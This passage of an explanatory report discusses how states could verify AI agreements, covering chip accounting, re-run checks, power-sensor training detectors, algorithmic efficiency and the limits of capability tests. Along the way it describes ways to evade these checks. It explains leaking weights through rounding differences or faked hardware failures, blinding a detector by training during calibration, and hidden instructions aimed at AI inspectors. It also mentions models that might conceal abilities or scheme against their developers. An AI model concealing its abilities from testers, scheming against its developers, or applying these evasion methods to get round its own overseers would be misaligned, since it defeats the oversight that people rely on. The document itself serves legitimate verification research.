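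A verifier can still work out a short message from its hash by hashing guesses until one matches. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash the whole vocabulary and look up every token of an answer. Cankaya and colleagues propose preventing this by hashing longer stretches of traffic together.

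Re-running is riskier because the computers doing it need the real data. The working paper proposes using at least three computers, built from different parts: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. All would receive the same data, and a verdict would leave the room only if they agreed. A rigged computer could still leak one bit of information each time it forced a disagreement, so the two sides would have to limit how many disagreements they tolerate.

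This arrangement does not require a chip that both states trust, which Cankaya considers nearly impossible to make. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are very hard to detect, even with an electron microscope.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was carried out correctly and reveal nothing else about it, might one day replace the isolated computers. According to the working paper, one system took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 28 of these chips could prove 3,000 samples in a day, but frontier models are much larger.

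### When a re-run gives a different answer

Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. AI chips do many additions in parallel, and the order of those additions can depend on the software version or on how many requests the chip is handling at once. A re-run may therefore not match the original exactly, even if nobody has cheated.

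A verifier could tolerate small differences, but an operator could use them to smuggle out information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator could hide about a tenth of a bit in each token this way. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips answering customers at full speed could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Exact re-runs would close this channel, and they now look feasible for inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most inference software gives identical results under identical conditions. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software, how the work was divided among chips, and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya also wrote a program that, running on ordinary processors,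 reproduced bit for bit the computations of a small language model on four types of Nvidia chip. Checking 3,200 samples this way would give a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1 percent of its records. By Cankaya's estimates, this would take at least 30 server processors a day.

The experiments did not cover training. Some training software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so repeating a run can give a different result even if the prover is honest. DeepSeek has trained a frontier model with software that keeps the order constant, so this may be a solvable engineering problem. In an online discussion of the working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya calls inference and training verification "different beasts" and recommends starting with inference. A prover could set aside some of its datacenters for inference only. If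 verified inference accounted for all of those datacenters' computing time, they could not have been used for training.

Even exact re-runs would let a little information leak out. An operator could fake hardware failures and encode a message in the points at which answers broke off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 1,000 bits a day this way. At that rate, sending a page of text would take about two weeks, and sending a whole model would take millions of years. But a page might be enough to describe a new algorithm that a hidden system had discovered.

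### Telling training from ordinary use

Re-running is expensive to set up, so researchers have also looked for simpler signs of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a sensor clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. A program learned the pattern of electric current during permitted work, when the chip was idle or running a model, and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, though the test was too short to measure the rate precisely.

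The sensor can also fail without anyone noticing. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording permitted work, the monitoring program learns to treat training as normal. In Kimpson's test, adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording used to set the alarm threshold made the program miss the best-disguised run completely, and it raised no extra alarms that might have revealed the problem. A verifier would have to supervise the recording and then test the program on training disguised as well as a cheater's would be.

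Kimpson used a very small model and did not let the cheater adapt to the detector. Such adaptation might matter a lot. Kimpson reports that Rahman and Tajdari's detector, which reads measurements from the chip itself, was 98 percent accurate overall but caught only 43 percent of training when it was disguised in one way the detector had not been trained to recognize. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, which also measures current, had similar trouble until they added a second test.

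Verification has also become harder because much of training now looks like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and a program adjusts its weights according to which attempts succeeded. Generating the attempts is inference, as is answering customers, so an operator could pass the attempts off as customer traffic and adjust the weights somewhere else. A re-run would confirm that the model wrote the text, but someone would have to read the text to judge its purpose. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could do this inside the isolated room, but they would have to resist any instructions hidden in the text that told them to approve it.

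### What exists so far

Nobody has yet shown that a complete system of this kind works at a large datacenter. The Oxford design is still conceptual, though companies already sell most of the components and stock exchanges use similar taps to monitor trading. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot the firm is building on one rack of H200s, using network taps and re-running.

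The startup Lucid Computing is preparing a more adversarial test, which it describes in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. It will fit monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is supposed to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute will try to defeat it, using a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails.

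Lucid Computing aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10 percent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000 of them. The company acknowledges that its testbed is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips. Its *AI Infra Field Guide* describes its other facility, a single cabinet for testing power, network and physical checks, which has no training cluster.

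Lucid has given itself 18 months. It cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that work to secure the re-running computers, install taps and physically protect sites was behind schedule. Attempts to break the re-running step had not begun.

Earlier forecasts were too hopeful in at least one respect. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought compute accounting might be less than a year away, and methods to validate most other declared AI work two to six years away. Two years later, the accounting method that the MIRI working paper depends on is still unpublished. A state that had to defend its negative claim in 2027 would probably have no tested system for its largest datacenters.

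A state could still prepare for later inspections. Shavit suggested that companies start publishing hashes of their training transcripts without waiting for an agreement. The hashes would commit a company to its records at a time when it had less reason to forge them, and inspectors could check the records against the hashes years later. The hashes would not show that the company had trained nothing else.

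## Could an unpublished research advance close the gap unnoticed?

A limit on a rival's hidden chips limits how much compute a covert project could use, but the capability of the resulting model also depends on the project's methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given level of ability requires, and it rises as methods improve. If a new training method reaches the same test scores with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled, and 10,000 hidden chips can do what used to take 30,000. An inspector who had counted those chips correctly would not notice the improvement, because the number of chips would be the same.

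Developers raise efficiency by changing a model's design, training procedure or training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion essay, suggests that better data may account for most of the gains. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and used about 3 percent of the compute.

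### How fast the requirement falls

To measure efficiency, researchers have to compare models released years apart, but most tests become too easy within months or a few years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place models and tests on a single scale, where a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50 percent. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test, and they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today would take 10²⁵ in a year.

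Other estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, cites three between roughly threefold and fourfold a year. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of ability.

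The figures differ so much partly because companies often don't publish how much compute they used, so researchers have few models to work with. Some estimates also rest on doubtful assumptions. One older study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI's essay, a critic has argued this could have inflated the study's estimated growth rate as much as ninefold.

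All these estimates describe abilities that some model already has. A latecomer can distill the leader's model, read its papers or hire its staff, but the first project to reach AGI would have no earlier AGI to distill. The highest rates therefore probably overstate how fast a covert project could reach the threshold first. They would be more relevant to a project following a rival that had already reached it.

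### How little compute frontier models take

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated the training compute, and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in ability. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about what the disclosure means for international agreements.

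Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, and 10,000 could do it in 289 days. No search can fully rule out hidden sites in that range. A state with such a site and Anthropic's methods and data could therefore have secretly trained one of these models in less than ten months.

The strongest models may have needed more compute. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, points out that "most" allows exceptions. He considers the possibility that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that later methods have cut that to about 10²⁶. Both figures are guesses. A model's training compute also excludes the experiments its developer ran to find the right methods, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

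The overestimates may matter more to a verifier than the figure itself. If outsiders overestimated the compute needed for models that anyone could buy access to, they could easily do the same for AGI, and so tolerate too many hidden chips.

### The crossing time

How long does a limit on hidden chips remain reassuring? Let *C* be the compute needed to reach the threshold with today's methods, *H* the compute a hidden cluster could deliver in one training run, and *g* the factor by which efficiency grows each year. After *t* years the threshold requires only *C*/*g*ᵗ. The hidden cluster can deliver that much when *C*/*g*ᵗ = *H*, which gives

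*t* = ln(*C*/*H*) / ln(*g*).

Nobody knows *C*, but suppose it is 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the figure that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. If 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents run for 100 days, *H* is 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so *C* is about 29 times *H*. The hidden cluster would become sufficient after 1.9 years if efficiency grows sixfold a year, or after 3.1 years if it grows threefold.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 10 |
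|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.5 years | 7.2 years | 4.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 10,000 | 8.2 years | 5.1 years | 3.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 100,000 | 4.8 years | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |

Better searches gain less time than one might expect. If inspectors could lower the upper bound on a rival's hidden compute from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000, they would gain only 1.3 years at sixfold annual growth. An error in *C* can cancel that gain. If reaching the threshold really takes 10²⁷ FLOP, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents gets there in seven months.

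To keep the same safety margin at sixfold annual growth, a verifier would have to lower a limit of 100,000 to about 17,000 after one year and below 3,000 after two. Satellites could easily miss a site that small.

The prover could also train for a year instead of 100 days. The project could then start after 1.1 years, but at sixfold growth it would finish at about the same time, because waiting for better methods helps as much as the extra computing. Adding chips would help more. If the hidden stock of chips doubled every year, the crossing time would fall from 1.9 years to 1.3.

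If the prover has secretly found methods *a* times as efficient as the best the verifier knows of, the crossing time is ln(*a*)/ln(*g*) years shorter than the verifier would estimate. At sixfold annual growth, a threefold secret advance would shorten it by about seven months. To close the gap at once, the prover would need a 29-fold advance, equal to nearly two years of the whole field's progress, without anyone outside learning of it.

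A lead of that size would be unusual among known companies. When Ho and colleagues ranked models in late 2025, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. The leading companies were therefore within about four or five months of each other, a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in compute at sixfold annual growth. But the ranking covers only models that outsiders could test. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a company may be able to keep its advances from spreading to the rest of the industry. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the most capable system Anthropic uses internally is unreleased.

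### Can a small team find the advance?

If a research advance takes a great deal of computing to discover, a limit on hidden chips also limits secret research. Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by cataloging 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett estimated how much computing the experiments in the original paper had used.

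About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. That was roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in under four days. Nine of the 36 innovations were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers could check the results without training a model. These nine used almost no compute, although they did need many chips for a short time.

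These figures probably understate how much computing the research needed. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and often the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. The catalog also covers only the first main stage of training and omits anything companies kept to themselves. Barnett found that the total capacity of the chips used for a typical innovation roughly doubled each year, which would bring the median to about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Even a site of that size would be hard to find. However, researchers who were short of chips would use them more carefully, so the work might need less computing than the papers report.

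*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives more weight to scale. It examines the sources of a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern features from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Most features cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even after adding estimates from other studies, the team could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

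They then trained models of increasing size, using both the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. They extrapolated this trend to 2023 compute budgets and estimated that switching to Transformers had made training 352 times more efficient. A better rule for balancing model size against data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they measured contributed only 2.6. The product of the unrounded factors is about 3,360. The earlier estimate was 6.5 times larger.

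Epoch AI's essay notes that the study extrapolates from experiments using at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to models trained with around 100,000 times as much. The study also stops in 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Barnett counts innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one contributed. The Transformer appears in both. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips from 2016, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Yet it accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and most of that gain appears only in large training runs. A secret team could therefore discover something equally important on equipment that no inspector would find. But it would need far more chips to benefit from the discovery, and perhaps even to recognize it, since Gundlach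 and colleagues point out that such an idea can look modest, or even harmful, in a small test.

### What a fixed number of chips can gain

The crossing-time formula assumes that a hidden cluster benefits from better methods as much as the rest of the industry does. Developers have been training with more compute every year, so some of the measured growth in efficiency may come from using old ideas at larger scale. A cluster that stayed the same size would not get that part of the gain.

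A gain of less than 100-fold in eleven years works out to at most about 1.5-fold a year. If a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents improved only that fast, it would cross the assumed threshold after about eight years instead of two. Diplomats would then have time to negotiate, build and test a monitoring system, whereas a two-year limit might lapse before they finished.

But eight years is probably too optimistic, because the small-scale figure is for models trained with far less than a billionth of the compute such a cluster could deliver. The cluster is large enough to use every innovation in either study. It would not benefit from future methods that help only at larger scales.

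*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the most extreme case with a simple equation. Let *T* be training compute and *A* the quality of the available algorithms, and suppose that ability equals *T* multiplied by whichever of *A* and *T* is smaller. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. If AI worked like this, a limit on hidden chips would cap ability however good the algorithms became. But the paper also suggests that developers may have found methods that favor large scale because they expected to have more chips. A covert project that knew it would never have more would look for methods that work well with few chips.

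Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the correction is probably small. The essay concerns AI that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips, and a hidden cluster would also have a fixed stock. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress by comparing each model with the next, so their estimates include the effect of only a little growth in compute. In an invented example, a company triples its training compute in a year and calculates that its methods have become about 3.3 times more efficient. With compute held fixed, they would have become 2.5 times more efficient. Using 2.5 instead of 3.3 in the formula raises the crossing time from 2.8 years to 3.7.

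Recent experience also suggests that methods can improve quickly without ever-larger training runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some of these advanced the frontier. For a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP and a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, a crossing time of two to four years therefore seems more likely than eight.

A verifier can still use the need for scale, because a covert team with a few hundred chips and a promising idea may be tempted to test it on a large declared cluster. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes that inspectors, or AI systems working for them, review the code of large training runs for new methods. An unfamiliar method would reveal that secret research had taken place somewhere. The review would not help if the team had enough hidden chips for its large runs too.

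### What DeepSeek's rivals missed

Outsiders can overlook an advance even when its developers publish it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, which the American company OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, and had cost much less to develop than leading American models. The security news site The Cipher Brief, quoted in AI Frontiers, reported that many leading developers were surprised, and that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were too. The Cipher Brief inferred that American intelligence agencies had not followed up their early research with a warning.

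Much of the groundwork for R1 was public. DeepSeek built it on its V3 model, which it had released the month before with a detailed technical report. V3 largely extended V2, which DeepSeek had described earlier in 2024. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett cataloged for V3, 12 came from other organizations. The drop in required compute also fit the general trend, since sixfold yearly growth in efficiency would have cut the compute needed to match o1 by almost half in four months. An analyst who had read the V2 paper could not have predicted when R1 would appear or how good it would be, but might have warned that a Chinese company could soon match American models with less compute.

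A government can correct that kind of failure by reading more closely. The IAEA already collects scientific papers as part of its nuclear inspections, and Scher thinks inspectors could do the same for AI. But a covert project would not publish, and the absence of papers would not stand out because many leading companies already keep their best methods secret.

### Evidence from people

When an advance is unpublished and needs few chips, the best remaining evidence may come from the people who know about it. Scher, who also works at MIRI, catalogs 28 ways to detect or discourage forbidden AI research under an international agreement. Eight target covert projects, 12 target companies and laboratories that inspectors already know about, and five target the use of declared chips. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

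Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find a covert project. Governments could offer secure channels, money and asylum for a whistleblower's family. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But reporting a crime to one's own government is much safer than telling a foreign rival about a state secret, so the SEC program makes the idea look more promising than it is. A verifier also can't count on luck like the family quarrel that led to the key defection from Iraq.

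The number of people worth watching is fairly small. Scher's estimates range from thousands (only technical staff at frontier companies) to tens of millions (every software engineer), and tens of thousands seems reasonable to Scher for people relevant to frontier research. Intelligence agencies could notice if several well-known researchers left their jobs without an obvious new employer. They could also use financial records to track unusual hiring and chip rentals.

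Inspectors could also interview researchers. The treaty banning chemical weapons already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee an interview to prevent abuse, but a scientist questioned in front of an official has good reason to repeat the government's account. Lie detectors would add little because scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool, even though the CIA requires them for its staff.

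An auditor who works inside a laboratory every day may learn more than one who visits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a similar plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Those evaluators would not work for a rival government, and letting Chinese officials into Anthropic on the same terms would expose the methods that make its models valuable. Scher's alternative is to have an AI system read a company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, but both sides would have to trust that system. Neither an auditor nor an AI reviewer at a declared laboratory would see a team working elsewhere.

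Hearing nothing is stronger evidence against a covert project if many people would know about it. Suppose each member of such a project has a 0.5 percent chance per year of giving it away, independently of the others. With 500 members, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 92 percent. A verifier who initially saw a 20 percent chance that the project existed should lower that estimate to about 2 percent after a year of hearing nothing. With 20 members, the chance of a leak is only about 10 percent, and the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent. In reality, the chances are not independent, since strict security lowers all of them together. The verifier would also have to recognize a true report among false ones, some of which its rival's enemies may have planted.

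### When AI does the research

A covert project needs fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research. Anthropic says that AI is already automating more of the work of building new models, and proposes that companies publish the share of that work AI does. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, finds that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

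According to Scher, most AI research today needs both human experts and computing power. Once AI systems are good enough, it will need only computing power. A government could then replace most of a 500-person laboratory with copies of a model, leaving far fewer people who could defect, change jobs or tell their families about the work. The remaining staff could be a small group chosen for loyalty. The copies would leave logs, but the government would control those logs.

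Human evidence would therefore be weakest when the prover was closest to the threshold, because a model that can run most of a research program is at least close to AGI. A verifier could partly compensate by asking how much of the prover's declared research is already done by AI. A low share at every declared company would suggest that the country still depended on human experts, though a covert project might be using a better model than any of those companies had.

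Automated researchers might also shorten the crossing time. If they doubled the pace of progress, two years of sixfold growth would take one year, and *g* would rise from 6 to 36. The hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would then be enough after 11 months instead of 1.9 years. It is uncertain whether they could do this with a fixed number of chips, because they would have to share those chips with their own experiments. Scher notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of computing power slows frontier research. The companies could help settle this by publishing how much faster their research goes when they give it more chips.

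## Can tests show that a model lacks an ability?

A verifier has to test the prover's declared models to learn what they can do, because counting chips and watching researchers reveals little about this. We assume for now that the developer hands over its best model and that neither the developer nor the model hides what the model can do.

A test is conclusive only when the model succeeds. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the task badly, left out a tool, stopped the attempt too early or picked the wrong task. A score is therefore only a lower bound on ability. How close it comes to the model's true ability depends on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance through prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's abilities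 describes only a test setup unless it also explains the elicitation.

### The case against upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's ability. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has elicited a model's best performance. A tester who has tried fifty prompts does not know whether another would work better. A model can also pick up skills from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails at every part of a task might manage the whole task after seeing a few worked examples.

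They make a partial exception for abilities that a human user has to draw out, where testers only need to be better at elicitation than the user. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that ordinary testers could match a government's specialists, but here the testers would be another government's specialists, so the two sides would be more evenly matched. The exception weakens as models approach AGI, because a very capable model could find uses for its abilities that neither team had thought of.

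Work since 2024 has not overturned the argument. Scher still considers upper bounds infeasible in 2026 and would treat test scores only as a reason to investigate further. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to work secretly against its developers. The reviewers object that DeepMind claimed the model lacked an ability but tested only its behavior on particular tasks.

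*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks that argument and finds that many objections would defeat it if it rested on the model's inability alone. The argument relies mostly on controls that would contain the model. A state trying to reassure a rival cannot rely on controls in the same way, because the rival mainly fears what the state itself would do with the model.

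Researchers have made more progress in measuring how much tests miss, and how late they may notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

### How late would a test notice?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put the idea of a lower bound into a formula. Let *y* be a model's true ability on a single scale, and *ŷ* the highest level that any test has demonstrated. The model always fails tests above its true ability, so *ŷ* can never exceed *y*. Let *r*(*u*) be the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*, which is higher when there are more and better tests around that level. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *x* is then

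P(*ŷ* ≤ *x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*.

If sensitivity has the same value *k* at every level, the estimate eventually trails the true level by 1/*k* on average. When the true level is *y*, the chance that no test has yet revealed that the model crossed a threshold *y*\* is exp(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*)).

Suppose ability rises by one unit every six months. With a *k* of 2, the estimate lags true ability by half a unit, or three months, and a threshold crossing has a 2 percent chance of going unnoticed for a year. With a *k* of 0.5, the lag is a full year and the chance rises to 37 percent.

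Real tests tend to be scarce at the highest levels of difficulty, because hard tasks take the longest to write. Bova and colleagues model this on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and few tests above 6. With the less sensitive of their two sets of tests, this scarcity raises the chance of missing that a model has crossed the threshold from just under 10 percent to 40 percent. If the threshold lies above the level where tests become scarce, the chance exceeds 80 percent with either set, so good tests at lower levels do not help much.

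A threshold near AGI would probably lie in that thin region. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a set of cybersecurity tasks, the longest of which would take a human expert 12 hours. Two models from the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded at nearly all of the longest ones, so the tasks could not show how much more the models could do. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studies a workaround that compares a new model's transcripts with those of reference models whose ability researchers have already estimated. But a verifier would have no reference model at the AGI threshold.

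The formula also leaves out false passes, such as when a model has seen the answers or cheats, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate. A verifier could use the formula to compare testing plans, but not to calculate how much a particular model's score understates its ability.

### One model, two scores

In July 2025, the evaluation group MathArena gave leading models the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best one for grading. Human graders gave the selected solutions 31.6 percent of the total points. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) then got the same model to solve five of the six problems without further training or tools.

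The model almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens before it could finish a proof, so a program let it continue in a second step. The program then had it check the proof line by line, as a strict grader would, and sent it back to fix the errors. The program accepted a proof only after it passed five checks. Google had released the model before the competition, so it could not have learned these problems in training.

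MathArena later ran the program on a university-level competition. The model's score rose from 57.7 to 94.5 percent, which would have moved it from 92nd place to 3rd among 434 human contestants. But the method uses a lot of computing time. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes settings that allow 100 parallel attempts, each with 30 rounds of checking and correction.

In an earlier set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the software flaws of one common type. With new tools and instructions from a Google project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly, according to Barnett and Thiergart. An inspector who relied on the first result in either case would have badly underestimated a finished model.

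### Better scaffolds and further training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives an early estimate of the gains from such improvements. It measures each technique by how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same gain without it. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a fivefold gain equals about 11 months of progress and a twentyfold gain about 20 months.

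These figures come from other researchers' published results, and many of the gains were limited to one type of task. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator does not make it a better programmer. Several of the techniques are now standard, so a competent tester would already use them.

More recent studies focus on scaffolds, the programs that run a model in a loop, give it tools and organize its work. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. One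 scaffold used a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap between scaffolds.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite an even wider range. On 89 tasks done by typing commands into a computer, the same model's success rate ran from 20 to 80 percent, depending on the scaffold. They also built a system around a tiny model, and it found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without the parts they had written by hand, the model found at most two. A scaffold like this adds human expertise on one narrow problem, so its success is weak evidence of whether a system is near AGI.

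There is also a theoretical reason to expect that testing a model alone will not be enough. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that, if a standard conjecture about the limits of fast parallel computation is true, a scaffold that runs a search can solve problems that no model of a certain kind can solve with only a short chain of reasoning. In the paper's experiments, models trained to imitate a scaffolded model of the same size never quite matched it, though larger models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap.

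However, a better-known scaffold does not always perform better. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, two commercial products that their makers had tuned for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Code and METR's scaffold performed equally well with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did slightly worse than METR's with GPT-5. Changing scaffolds may therefore help testers most when the one they have is poor.

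Building a good scaffold is also becoming easier. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger AI systems wrote scaffolds for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, to help it work out what other people believe. Its score rose from 0.49 to an average of 0.76, and to 0.91 with the best scaffold. A human-inspired scaffold reached 0.94. A verifier could likewise have its own strongest model write scaffolds for testing the prover's model.

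Further training can change a model more than a scaffold can. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 mainly with reinforcement learning, so an inspector's tests of V3 in December 2024 would not have measured R1's abilities.

Such training can also take little compute. Davidson and colleagues found that it usually took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, 1 percent is 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents could perform in 29 days. Companies now use far more than that for reinforcement learning, but a state could still pass a test honestly and then improve the model at a site too small for its rival to find.

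### More computing time

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may read and write during a task. The limit keeps tests affordable, and until recently it made little difference, because models got stuck long before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that this had changed by November 2025. Models solved about 8 percent of its tasks only when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

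Raising the token limit can greatly increase a model's measured time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of cybersecurity task at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since it exceeds the longest task in the set. Progress over the past year also looked about 60 percent faster at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

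In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds in other fields. They gave six models far more tokens than usual on five sets of tasks, let them submit repeated answers, and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. In half the runs, they told the model after each answer whether it was correct.

| Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain from the higher limit |
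|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Computer operation (TerminalBench) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

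The gains in the first two rows varied a great deal between models, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems.

These results suggest that testers should keep raising the limit until the score stops rising. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this principle. This would be better than relying on a single score, but a score that has stopped rising doesn't prove that the model can do no better. On the medical questions, all six models' scores leveled off within the usual limit. Yet when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of questions with at least one good enough answer rose from 50 to 78 percent. A user would still need some way to recognize the good answer.

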